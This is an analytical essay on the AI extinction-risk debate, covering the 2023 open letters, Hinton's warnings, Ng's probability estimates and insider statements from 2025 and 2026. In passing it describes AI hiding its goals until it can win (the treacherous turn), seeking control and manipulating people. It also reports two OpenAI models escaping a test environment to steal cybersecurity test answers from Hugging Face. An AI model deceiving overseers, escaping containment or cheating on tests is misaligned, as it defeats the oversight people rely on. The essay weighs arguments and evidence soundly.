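Bareis and colleagues find that papers predicting a sudden loss of control are often unclear about what signs to look for beforehand. The problem is worse for some theories, such as the "treacherous turn" Häggström describes, in which an AI hides its real goals until it is strong enough to win. Critics can fairly ask whether anything would reassure someone who believes this, since a safe AI and a patient, dangerous one would both behave well.

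Evidence can still change a belief that an AI system has hidden goals. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, and that tests would catch 30% of dangerous systems misbehaving and 10% of safe ones. If the tests catch the system misbehaving, the estimate should rise to 43%. If they don't, it should fall to 16%. If dangerous systems would behave exactly like safe ones during tests, the estimate should stay at 20% whatever the result. It is a mistake to treat both good and bad behaviour as proof that a system is dangerous.

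*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), by a writer sympathetic to AI safety, raises a related worry. It lists many arguments for the same conclusion and treats their number as weak evidence against their quality. Several good arguments do make a conclusion more likely, but if a person stops believing one of them and her estimate of the risk doesn't change, that argument was probably never the reason for her belief.

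Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry", and by 2024 he was asking critics for a technical method that demonstrably controls even current AI. The request is specific, but a critic who thinks superintelligence is centuries away might reasonably answer that he doesn't need a method for controlling it yet.

### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

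Richards and colleagues compare the case for worrying to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, even if hell is unlikely. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it would outrank every other problem.

One of Bengio's two replies is that 5%, the median in the AI Impacts survey, isn't a tiny probability. This is right if the figure is meaningful, but he also says such polls aren't enough on their own to drive policy, and Richards and colleagues think the true probability is far lower.

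Häggström's other reply, that nobody has to count the loss as infinite, is better. The death of everyone now alive would be eight billion deaths, so a one in ten million chance of it would mean 800 expected deaths. That deserves some money but wouldn't outrank everything else. The enormous totals come from also counting all the people who might live in the future. Häggström still accepts that reasoning but no longer likes to use it in public, because it may make the danger sound remote to people who could die of it themselves.

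Elsewhere on his list, Bengio writes that the stakes would demand attention even if the probability were low. He doesn't say how low, so this comes close to the wager he rejects. Price does suggest a threshold. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and he offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. The comparison is strange, because people take millions of flights and there is only one humanity. Also, no one could show that a new and powerful technology was that safe, so the rule, taken strictly, might forbid nearly all such technologies. Price accepts this objection as reasonable in general, but says it doesn't apply here because the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny.

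He is right that a worse disaster is worth investigating at a lower probability, but its severity shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of how likely it is.

### Treating disagreement as denial

Häggström thinks the AI ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain why, and that their arguments tend to fail when they do. He therefore looks for psychological explanations. He suggests that they may have mocked science fiction so often that they have come to believe their own jokes. Another possibility he raises is that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups can't make sense of a danger that kills everyone equally.

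He admits this is the most speculative part of his essay. It is also unfair to many critics. His "typical example" of a weak counterargument is one panel debate, and he doesn't discuss the Noema essay, which gives reasons about supply chains, robotics and evolution that deserve an answer. A sceptic could equally say that mathematicians like Häggström are drawn to neat arguments about the end of the world.

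Price comes close to making the same mistake. Because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe could do so much harm, he recommends scepticism towards anyone who is "overly dismissive", even an expert in the field. He asks whether such people have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong. That is a good question for LeCun, but an expert who has thought hard and concluded that the risk is tiny will also sound dismissive. If listeners discount her view for that reason, they will take only worried experts seriously.

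## Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the open letters of 2023

Many critics who call extinction risk a distraction were responding to events in the spring of 2023. In just over two months, thousands of people signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to talk about the dangers of AI, and several hundred scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. People have cited all three events ever since as evidence of what experts think.

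### The call for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March and published six days later. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. The institute also called for new regulators, watermarks to help people recognise AI-made media, and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

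The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether we should automate all the jobs, "risk loss of control of our civilization" or let machines flood us with propaganda. It gave no probability for any of these outcomes.

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented by the next day. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began to verify each new name.

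People refused to sign for different reasons. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", which is a serious problem for a rule that depends on that threshold. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis accepted in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the risks were real, but objected that the pause would mainly stop OpenAI and let its competitors catch up. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021. These facts are a reason to doubt Musk's motives, but not those of the many signers who had no rival company to protect.

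Mitchell and her co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which the letter cited, also replied. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, criticized the letter for addressing none of the harms AI was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products produce, and they wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

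The word "none" is unfair, since the institute had mentioned propaganda and asked for watermarks, which Gebru and colleagues also supported. But they were right that it offered nothing to the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies. They also caught an embarrassing footnote in which the institute listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, even though eugenics had already been catastrophic.

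### Signing a letter you disagree with

Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, wondered whether the signers believed what they had signed. For their course paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed 143 early signers, received 37 replies and interviewed 21 people.

Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

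They signed the letter because they expected it to get attention. Baeza-Yates noticed that the main signers were famous enough to make an impact. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. All of them thought companies were developing AI too fast, but most were worried about misinformation, jobs or the power of a few firms. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried most about extinction. He thought even a 1% chance was reason enough not to build such systems.

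Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, was angry that content moderators in Kenya did traumatic work for little pay and with no psychological support. Gebru and colleagues made a very similar complaint in their reply to the letter, but they condemned the letter and he signed it. So the decision to sign depended partly on whether people thought the letter would help, and not only on what they feared.

The study can't show how common such reservations were, because about three-quarters of the people the students emailed didn't reply, and signers with doubts may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The total number of signatures is also uncertain, since Struckman and Kupiec gave it as over 50,000 while the Future of Life Institute's page shows 31,810. But Vardi's case alone shows that a signature doesn't necessarily mean agreement with the text. The institute seemed to recognise this problem,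 warning in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its explanations did not necessarily reflect the signers' views.

### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton had signed neither the pause letter nor a separate letter about the risks of AI, which 19 current and former leaders of the AAAI published several days later. In an interview published on 1 May, Metz (2023), *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, he explained that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit his job, which he had now done.

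Hinton was worried about AI even though he hadn't signed the March letter. A missing name is at least as hard to interpret as a signature, because loyalty, caution, dislike of the wording or never having seen the text can all keep someone from signing.

The day the interview appeared, Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). He was correcting some readers' impression that he had left to attack the company. Hinton, who was 75, also gave his age as part of the reason for leaving.

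Reporters also misread his view of the pause. Analytics India Magazine reported in *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* that he had supported the people who signed the letter. In fact, he said that stopping AI development might be rational but that expecting it was naive, because companies and countries compete. The mistake is understandable, since he had also told Metz that he didn't think companies should scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. That view is compatible with thinking that a call to stop would be hopeless.

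### What changed his mind

Hinton used to think that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", as quoted in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*. Two days after the Metz interview appeared, he gave his reasons for changing his mind at a conference at MIT. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports the main ones:

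- **Copies can share what they learn.** Many copies of one model can run on different machines, and when one learns something, the others can have it too. A person who has learned quantum mechanics has to teach it to someone else slowly and painfully.
- **They store more with less.** Language models had far fewer connections than a human brain but knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person.
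- **Control is useful for almost any goal.** Hinton thought that an AI able to set its own subgoals would quickly realise this.
- **They can learn to manipulate people.** An AI that has read every novel and all of Machiavelli could get people to do things that it can't do directly.

Hinton's expertise adds the most credibility to the first two points. He had worked on neural networks since 1972, and few people were better placed to judge how they learn. A novice therefore has good reason to listen to his claim that they may have a better way of learning than the brain does. However, both points are about how capable AI could become, not whether it would turn against people.

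Hinton's point about control is instrumental convergence, which Russell had explained in 2019 using the example of a coffee robot. Hinton's Turing Award doesn't make that argument stronger, and a novice can assess much of it without knowing who is making it. How easily AI could manipulate voters or soldiers depends partly on psychology and politics, where Hinton has no more expertise than many others.

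Hinton's change of mind is a different kind of evidence. He had devoted his career to this technology and told Metz that part of him now regretted his life's work, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as self-serving. But reporters write about scientists who change their minds and rarely about the hundreds who don't, so the news makes such changes seem more common than they are.

The press played up Hinton's authority by calling him the "godfather of AI", often in the headline. The nickname conveys his importance but not his area of expertise. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, is also called a godfather of AI, so the headline "godfather of AI dismisses extinction fears" would have been just as accurate. A reader in May 2023 could easily have seen Hinton's warning in five different places, but these were all reports of one man's opinion.

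### The forecast about radiologists

Goldman thought track records were perhaps the most useful evidence for a novice, and Hinton's includes a famous prediction. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected, including Bengio.

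Ten years later, radiologists are doing very well. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% after 2016, to 400 radiologists (Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The US government expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*). A doctor writing in The New Republic knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

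(Not every reported shortage is relevant. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points to a lack of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco area, but Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the scans.)

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, cited the failed forecast to criticize Hinton in September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), he called it absurdly wrong and argued that Hinton's figure of about 10% for the chance of human extinction had no rigorous science behind it either. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, but Huang's argument still deserves an answer.

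Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which helps to locate the error. The prediction that AI would interpret images better than radiologists do was partly right, at least for some tasks. According to Knowable Magazine, the big question now is how to combine humans and AI, rather than which does statistically better at a given task. The advice also assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists if AI could interpret the images. But radiologists do other work, and someone has to check the AI's work for mistakes. One radiologist at the Mayo Clinic still has her job even though an AI tool saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

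So Hinton moved too quickly from what AI can do to what would happen in the world. That should worry anyone who relies on him for the claim that very capable AI would take control, which involves a similar step. But there is an important difference, because hospitals could choose how much work to give to AI, and people would lose that choice in the scenario Hinton now fears.

WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* gives the usual reason for trusting Hinton, which is that he believed in neural networks when almost nobody else did, and was right. He also says he used to expect human-level AI much too late. His forecast about one profession, in contrast, was too early, so a listener can't correct his forecasts by moving them all in the same direction.

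A rough calculation shows that one famous mistake is weak evidence about a forecaster. Suppose a listener gives Hinton a 50% chance of being a good forecaster of AI, and thinks that good forecasters get 30% of their bold predictions wrong and poor ones get 70% wrong. The mistake about radiologists lowers the chance that he is good to 30%. Counting his bet on neural networks as a correct prediction raises it back to 50%. That success may deserve less weight, though, because the public rarely hears from scientists who spent 40 years on an unpopular idea that failed.

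Hinton's use of the phrase "completely obvious" is a good reason to ignore how confident he sounds. He has since become more modest about his numbers, and said a later estimate of 20% within 20 years was one of several that were "all just gut feelings" (Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*).

### Twenty-two words

On 30 May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the shortest of the texts, the *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

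This time Hinton signed, along with Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people who worked in AI had signed by the day the statement came out. Neither LeCun nor any of the leaders of Meta, where he worked, had signed. LeCun's decision fits what he had been arguing since 2019. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the trouble with fake names.

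| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority |
| Reasons | Propaganda, jobs, loss of control and others | None |
| Who would have to act | AI companies, or governments if companies refused | Nobody in particular |
| Signers from the leading AI companies | Few | Many, including three chief executives |

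Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the sentence was short so that people could sign it even if they disagreed about the exact danger or the remedy. A long list of proposals, he said, "dilutes the message". Suppose a letter makes five claims and 80% of experts accept each one, independently of the others. Then 33% would accept all five (0.8⁵), while 80% would sign a letter with one claim.

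Some people sign anyway, as Vardi did, and nobody can tell which claims they support. A single sentence avoids this problem too, because anyone who signs the center's statement has at least said that AI could cause extinction and that the world should do something about it.

But the center got this agreement by leaving out nearly everything a government would need to know. The sentence gives no probability or date and doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone, so people who want to ban advanced AI and people racing to build it can both sign it. A pause would have delayed OpenAI's work by six months, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, could sign the statement without committing the company to anything, so his signature is weak evidence of what he would do about the risk.

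The Center for AI Safety's publicity made stronger claims than the statement itself. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk of extinction as "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signers had agreed only that both risks should be priorities, which doesn't require them to be the same size. The center also wrote that the coalition was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, though signatures can't establish that, even when the signers are famous.

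### Signers out of how many?

Neither text can show what share of AI researchers agree with it, because a list of signatures doesn't record how many people saw the text and didn't sign. Hendrycks's center first sent its one-sentence statement to a few well-known experts, and it then spread through the AI companies. A list of 350 signatures could mean that about 88% of the people who saw the statement signed it, if 400 saw it, or about 9%, if 4,000 did.

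The share of researchers who signed doesn't measure how common concern was in the field. Even if all 350 signers were among the roughly 20,000 researchers on the AI Impacts team's list, they would be less than 2% of it, but most of the others had probably never been asked to sign.

People on both sides guessed at what their silent colleagues thought. Hendrycks said it was a misconception that there were only "a handful of doomers", because many researchers were worried in private. The Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning claimed that a large, quiet majority didn't share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd". Researchers had guessed their colleagues' views badly when Julian Michael's team tested them a year earlier. The AI Impacts survey that autumn gave both Hendrycks and Manning some support, since worry and optimism were both common among its respondents.

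The list of signatories refutes the claim that nobody who builds AI takes the risk of extinction seriously. A few signatures from people like Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on every version of GPT, are enough to refute it, whatever share of AI developers signed.

The center's other stated aim was to create "common knowledge" that experts were worried, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who is privately afraid may keep quiet because she expects colleagues to laugh. Once Hinton and Bengio have signed publicly, she knows that her colleagues have also seen their names, and she can raise the subject more easily. For this purpose, too, the center needed only enough prominent signatories.

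### Andrew Ng asks around

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Coursera and once led the Google Brain research team, respected many of the people who had signed but couldn't understand why they had. In June he wrote his own open letter, Ng (2023), *Existential Risk?*, in which he said he struggled to see any meaningful risk of extinction. He felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, so he promised to talk to people who were worried and report back.

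He talked to Hinton that month. According to Analytics India Magazine, they agreed that AI researchers needed a consensus like the one among climate scientists, because politicians can otherwise pick whichever expert suits them. Hinton thought researchers should first settle whether chatbots understand what they say. He believed they do, and that agreeing on this would bring researchers' views of the risk closer together.

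That was a sensible attempt to find the main source of disagreement, but the comparison with climate science is misleading if it suggests that experts should try to agree to gain influence. Agreement among climate scientists is persuasive because it came from measurements. If AI researchers agreed because disagreement looked bad, a novice would learn very little from their consensus.

In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published at Halloween, Ng (2023) reported that the people he had consulted worried that someone would use AI to make a bioweapon, or that AI would unintentionally wipe us out, as humans have done to other species. He found their arguments "frustratingly vague" and thought they came down to "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't disprove this, just as he couldn't prove that our radio signals won't lead aliens to destroy us. He also reported that some high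 school students had become nervous about AI because they didn't want to contribute to human extinction.

Ng kept his promise, but he didn't name the people he had spoken to or set out their arguments in any detail, so his readers couldn't judge how good the opposing case was. He also left out the argument that control is a useful subgoal, which Hinton had been making in public since May.

He was more specific in a statement to the US Senate later that year. In Ng, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he worked through one scenario for the next 100 years:

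1. A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
2. Other AI systems fail to notice or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
3. It gains the ability to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, and he wanted government agencies to make a proper estimate. The calculation is still useful because opponents can identify exactly which number they reject.

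The probabilities for steps 2 and 3 should assume that the earlier steps have happened. An AI that had gone rogue without its developers preventing it might well be good at hiding, and other systems trained in similar ways might have the same flaw. If step 2 were 50% and step 3 were 20%, the result would be 1 in 10,000, a thousand times Ng's figure.

Step 1 matters most, however, because if its probability really is below 1 in 1,000, this scenario can't be more likely than 0.1%, even if steps 2 and 3 are certain. Ng gave the low figure because he thought today's AI already knows people want it to obey the law and avoid harm. Steven Byrnes's reply to Melanie Mitchell, that knowing what people want is different from caring about it, also applies here. In Hinton's version, the AI doesn't need to start with a goal that involves killing anyone. Ng was also estimating the risk from a single route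 to extinction, and the total risk must be at least as high as the risk from any one route.

Ng told the senators that they needed something better than "appealing to authority and taking the average of people's opinions". But he later relied on majority expert opinion himself to reassure them about bioweapons. He isn't a biologist, so he had asked some biologists, and he reported that most of them thought these weapons would be hard to make even with AI.

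## Warnings from scientists and AI company staff in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, went further. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Unlike the one-sentence statement of 2023, it proposed a policy. But a ban would not have affected most signers' own work, because they weren't building superintelligence. Nine months later, many people who were trying to build it signed a much milder statement.

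### A request for brakes

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies wrote that their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to coordinate a slowdown, so the employees asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

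The signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They published the statement on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. The models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They gave no probability of disaster and didn't mention extinction. They also didn't say what would justify slowing down or who would decide. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause". But Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the statement that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

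Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that nearly 1,400 people had signed by September. They also wrote that the signers wanted the government to regulate AI and rein in Big Tech, but the request itself was much narrower.

The request also suits the companies fairly well. A slowdown that binds everybody leaves each company in the same competitive position, so an executive can sincerely sign and still go as fast as possible until the tools exist. Signing shows that an executive sees a danger in the race, but not that he would accept a weaker position for his company to reduce it.

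### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, giving up a job he had held for about four months. He had previously worked at OpenAI. He claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

He criticised both companies. He thought staff at OpenAI hadn't deeply taken in what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic had but felt they had to get there first because no rival would be as responsible (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

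Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He considered it irresponsible to take part in the race at all.

Forlini (2026) complained that he never answered the most essential question, which is what people are supposed to do about it. That is a little harsh, because someone can recognize a danger without having a detailed plan to prevent it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he thought the escapes from test environments had made agreements between American companies on pacing more viable, though he didn't think the US was on track to prevent a global race. He also urged researchers at the companies to demand different conditions.

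### What Hubinger said about present models

Evan Hubinger's reply drew much more attention to the story because he was still at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he himself put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to develop one.

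In a follow-up post, he pointed to Anthropic's own risk report, which found little chance that current AI could gain that kind of power. He feared future systems, especially ones capable of recursive self-improvement. Most headlines dropped this caveat, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Gold and colleagues included it, but printed his estimate as *under* 10%, the opposite of what he wrote.

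The caveat affects how much of the 10% risk falls in the next few years. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a 4% to 5% chance by the end of 2030. If present models are fairly safe and later ones aren't, more of the risk falls in the later years and the chance by 2030 is lower. So Hubinger could agree that AI developers believe in the danger without sharing Coxon's sense of how soon it might come.

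Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance of catastrophe from losing control of AI, and called the two figures close. But the survey set no deadline and counted permanent disempowerment as well as death. Hubinger gave more than 10% to a worse outcome within ten years, so he was probably considerably more worried than the median researcher.

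Several other probabilities circulated that autumn, and people quoted them as if they measured the same thing:

| Who | When | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | September | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could" happen |
| Hubinger | September | AI kills everyone | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Hinton | September | AI wipes out humanity | Ten years | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
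| Coxon | October | Humanity loses control of AI | None | More likely than not |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | October | AI takeover | None | Roughly one in three |

The figures range from 10% to over 50%, but they could all come from people with the same opinion about extinction, since

P(extinction from loss of control) = P(loss of control) × P(extinction, if people lose control).

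Coxon and Turner didn't say how often they think loss of control would end in extinction, so readers can't tell from their estimates of loss of control which of them considers extinction more likely. Someone who puts loss of control at 55% and thinks a fifth of such cases end in extinction arrives at an 11% chance of extinction, as does someone who puts it at 33% and thinks a third do.

Coxon also told the Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027. State of AI calls this a testable prediction, but it could be confirmed and not refuted, because if people are still in charge in 2028, Coxon can say that the most aggressive scenarios didn't happen.

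### Colleagues who agreed, and the ones nobody heard from

Other employees soon backed Coxon. Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, said the sentiment was common among her peers.

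Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't go as far as some others who joined in. He wrote that he didn't know what probability he would put on literal extinction, but he found the pace of development terrifying and thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

Wolfe's post appears in Zeteo's collection of nine experts warning about AI. Because the collection includes only people who gave warnings, it leaves out anyone who thinks the warnings are wrong. Replies to a viral post can be skewed in a similar way if worried people are more likely to reply. For example, if 600 of 2,000 researchers were very worried, and one in 20 of them replied compared with one in 200 of the others, the public would see 30 replies from the worried group and seven from the rest. Worried researchers would seem to outnumber the others by about four to one, even though they made up less than a third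 of the total.

The real proportions could be better or worse than that. Employees who think Coxon is talking nonsense may not want to argue with senior colleagues, and those who agree with him may not want to embarrass the company just before it sells shares to the public.

Open disagreement came mostly from outside the companies' safety teams. That month, Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed Hinton's 10% estimate as unscientific, and in November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expected human institutions to limit the speed of AI's effects. The best evidence of quieter disagreement is the older 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 53% of researchers put the chance of AI ever causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment below 10%. Unless opinion has changed a lot since then, Hubinger's estimate is higher than that of most people in his field.

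### Was it marketing?

People had accused Anthropic of stoking fear for its own benefit long before Coxon left. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Axios' *New AI battle* (2025)). A security expert in Crilly (2026), *Security expert*, called Anthropic's warnings about its own AI pure hype. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many readers saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications mistake or a calculated attempt to stir up fear, weeks before an expected share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

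The theory that Anthropic planned this doesn't fit the details well. An advertisement might call a product frighteningly powerful, but it wouldn't normally add that the company is irresponsible and has no plan for controlling it. State of AI points out that banks preparing a share sale try to prevent such headlines. Anthropic also tried to reassure people, which a company trying to frighten them would be unlikely to do. When CNN asked for comment, the company directed its reporters to Hubinger's calmer follow-up, and a spokesperson told City AM that Anthropic had some of the industry's strongest safeguards (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

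A weaker version of the theory, that Anthropic benefits from sincere fear without staging it, is harder to dismiss. The company's reputation for caution sets it apart from rivals and attracts staff, including Coxon, who joined partly because of it. This would explain why Anthropic tolerates employees like Hubinger, but it is no reason to think they are lying.

Companies' lobbying is better evidence than their public statements. The New York politician Alex Bores accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what they say in public, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). In Sacks's theory, a company pushes for rules that hurt its competitors, while Bores described a company fighting rules. Sacks was talking about Anthropic and Bores about OpenAI, so both could be right.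 But critics who make both accusations against the same company should say which laws they mean.

### The reaction in Washington

Trump told reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, and he has also called such fears a "hoax". He was worried about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind (Constantin (2026), *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). His administration may not be united on this, as Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) describes a quiet split over whether to rein in AI.

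Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that the US can't pause because China won't. This is an argument about policy, and someone who thinks extinction is quite likely could still accept it. It would apply to *Pacing the Frontier* if the signers wanted America to slow down alone, but they asked for an international effort for this reason.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, attributed the reaction to Coxon to "fear of data centers, fear of change" and other fears gathered into "one well-written tweet". That may explain why the post was popular, but it doesn't show whether Coxon was correct. Michael also had his own quarrel with Anthropic. His department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company after a dispute over military uses, and in August a judge had struck down one of the government's measures against the company as retaliation (The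 Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026)).

Others in Washington took the warning seriously. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders argued that "the very people building this technology admit" the danger (Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*). The word "admit" makes an opinion sound like a confession. A tobacco executive who admits that cigarettes cause cancer is conceding what his company's studies have shown, but Hubinger was making a forecast and has no comparable evidence that proves it.

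Days after the resignation, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Late that month, Trump signed an agreement that sets out voluntary steps for companies and largely lets them police themselves (Izaguirre (2026), *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October the New York City Council questioned three former employees of AI companies and staff from four AI companies. It was considering ten bills, including proposals to require outside approval of AI systems used in the city and to give whistleblowers a share of fines. Coxon testified voluntarily. Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and co-written *AI 2027*, testified by video under subpoena. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that SpaceXAI, Musk's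 company, did not attend despite a subpoena.

The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company's representative to quantify the worst-case risk, and none gave a number. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

Dwyer's answer was better. If a company should refuse any risk above, say, one in a million, it doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1% or 20% before refusing. The exact risk matters more to a council deciding how much of a burden to place on everyone else. But Dwyer also set a strict standard for her own employer, saying that companies shouldn't train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep the models under control.

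OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Nine days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". These statements don't flatly contradict Dwyer, since OpenAI may have had a strong case for that model, or planned to train it cautiously. The Council would have learned more from asking what that case was than from a percentage.

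### What insiders are in a position to know

Former employees told the Council things that outsiders couldn't easily find out. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Turner said he sent Google DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop a deal with the Pentagon, and that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. These are claims about events the two men witnessed, and a council with subpoena powers can check them.

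Their probabilities also depend on how governments or armies would respond. Coxon may know what an unreleased model can do, but he, like Hinton, is not an expert on those responses.

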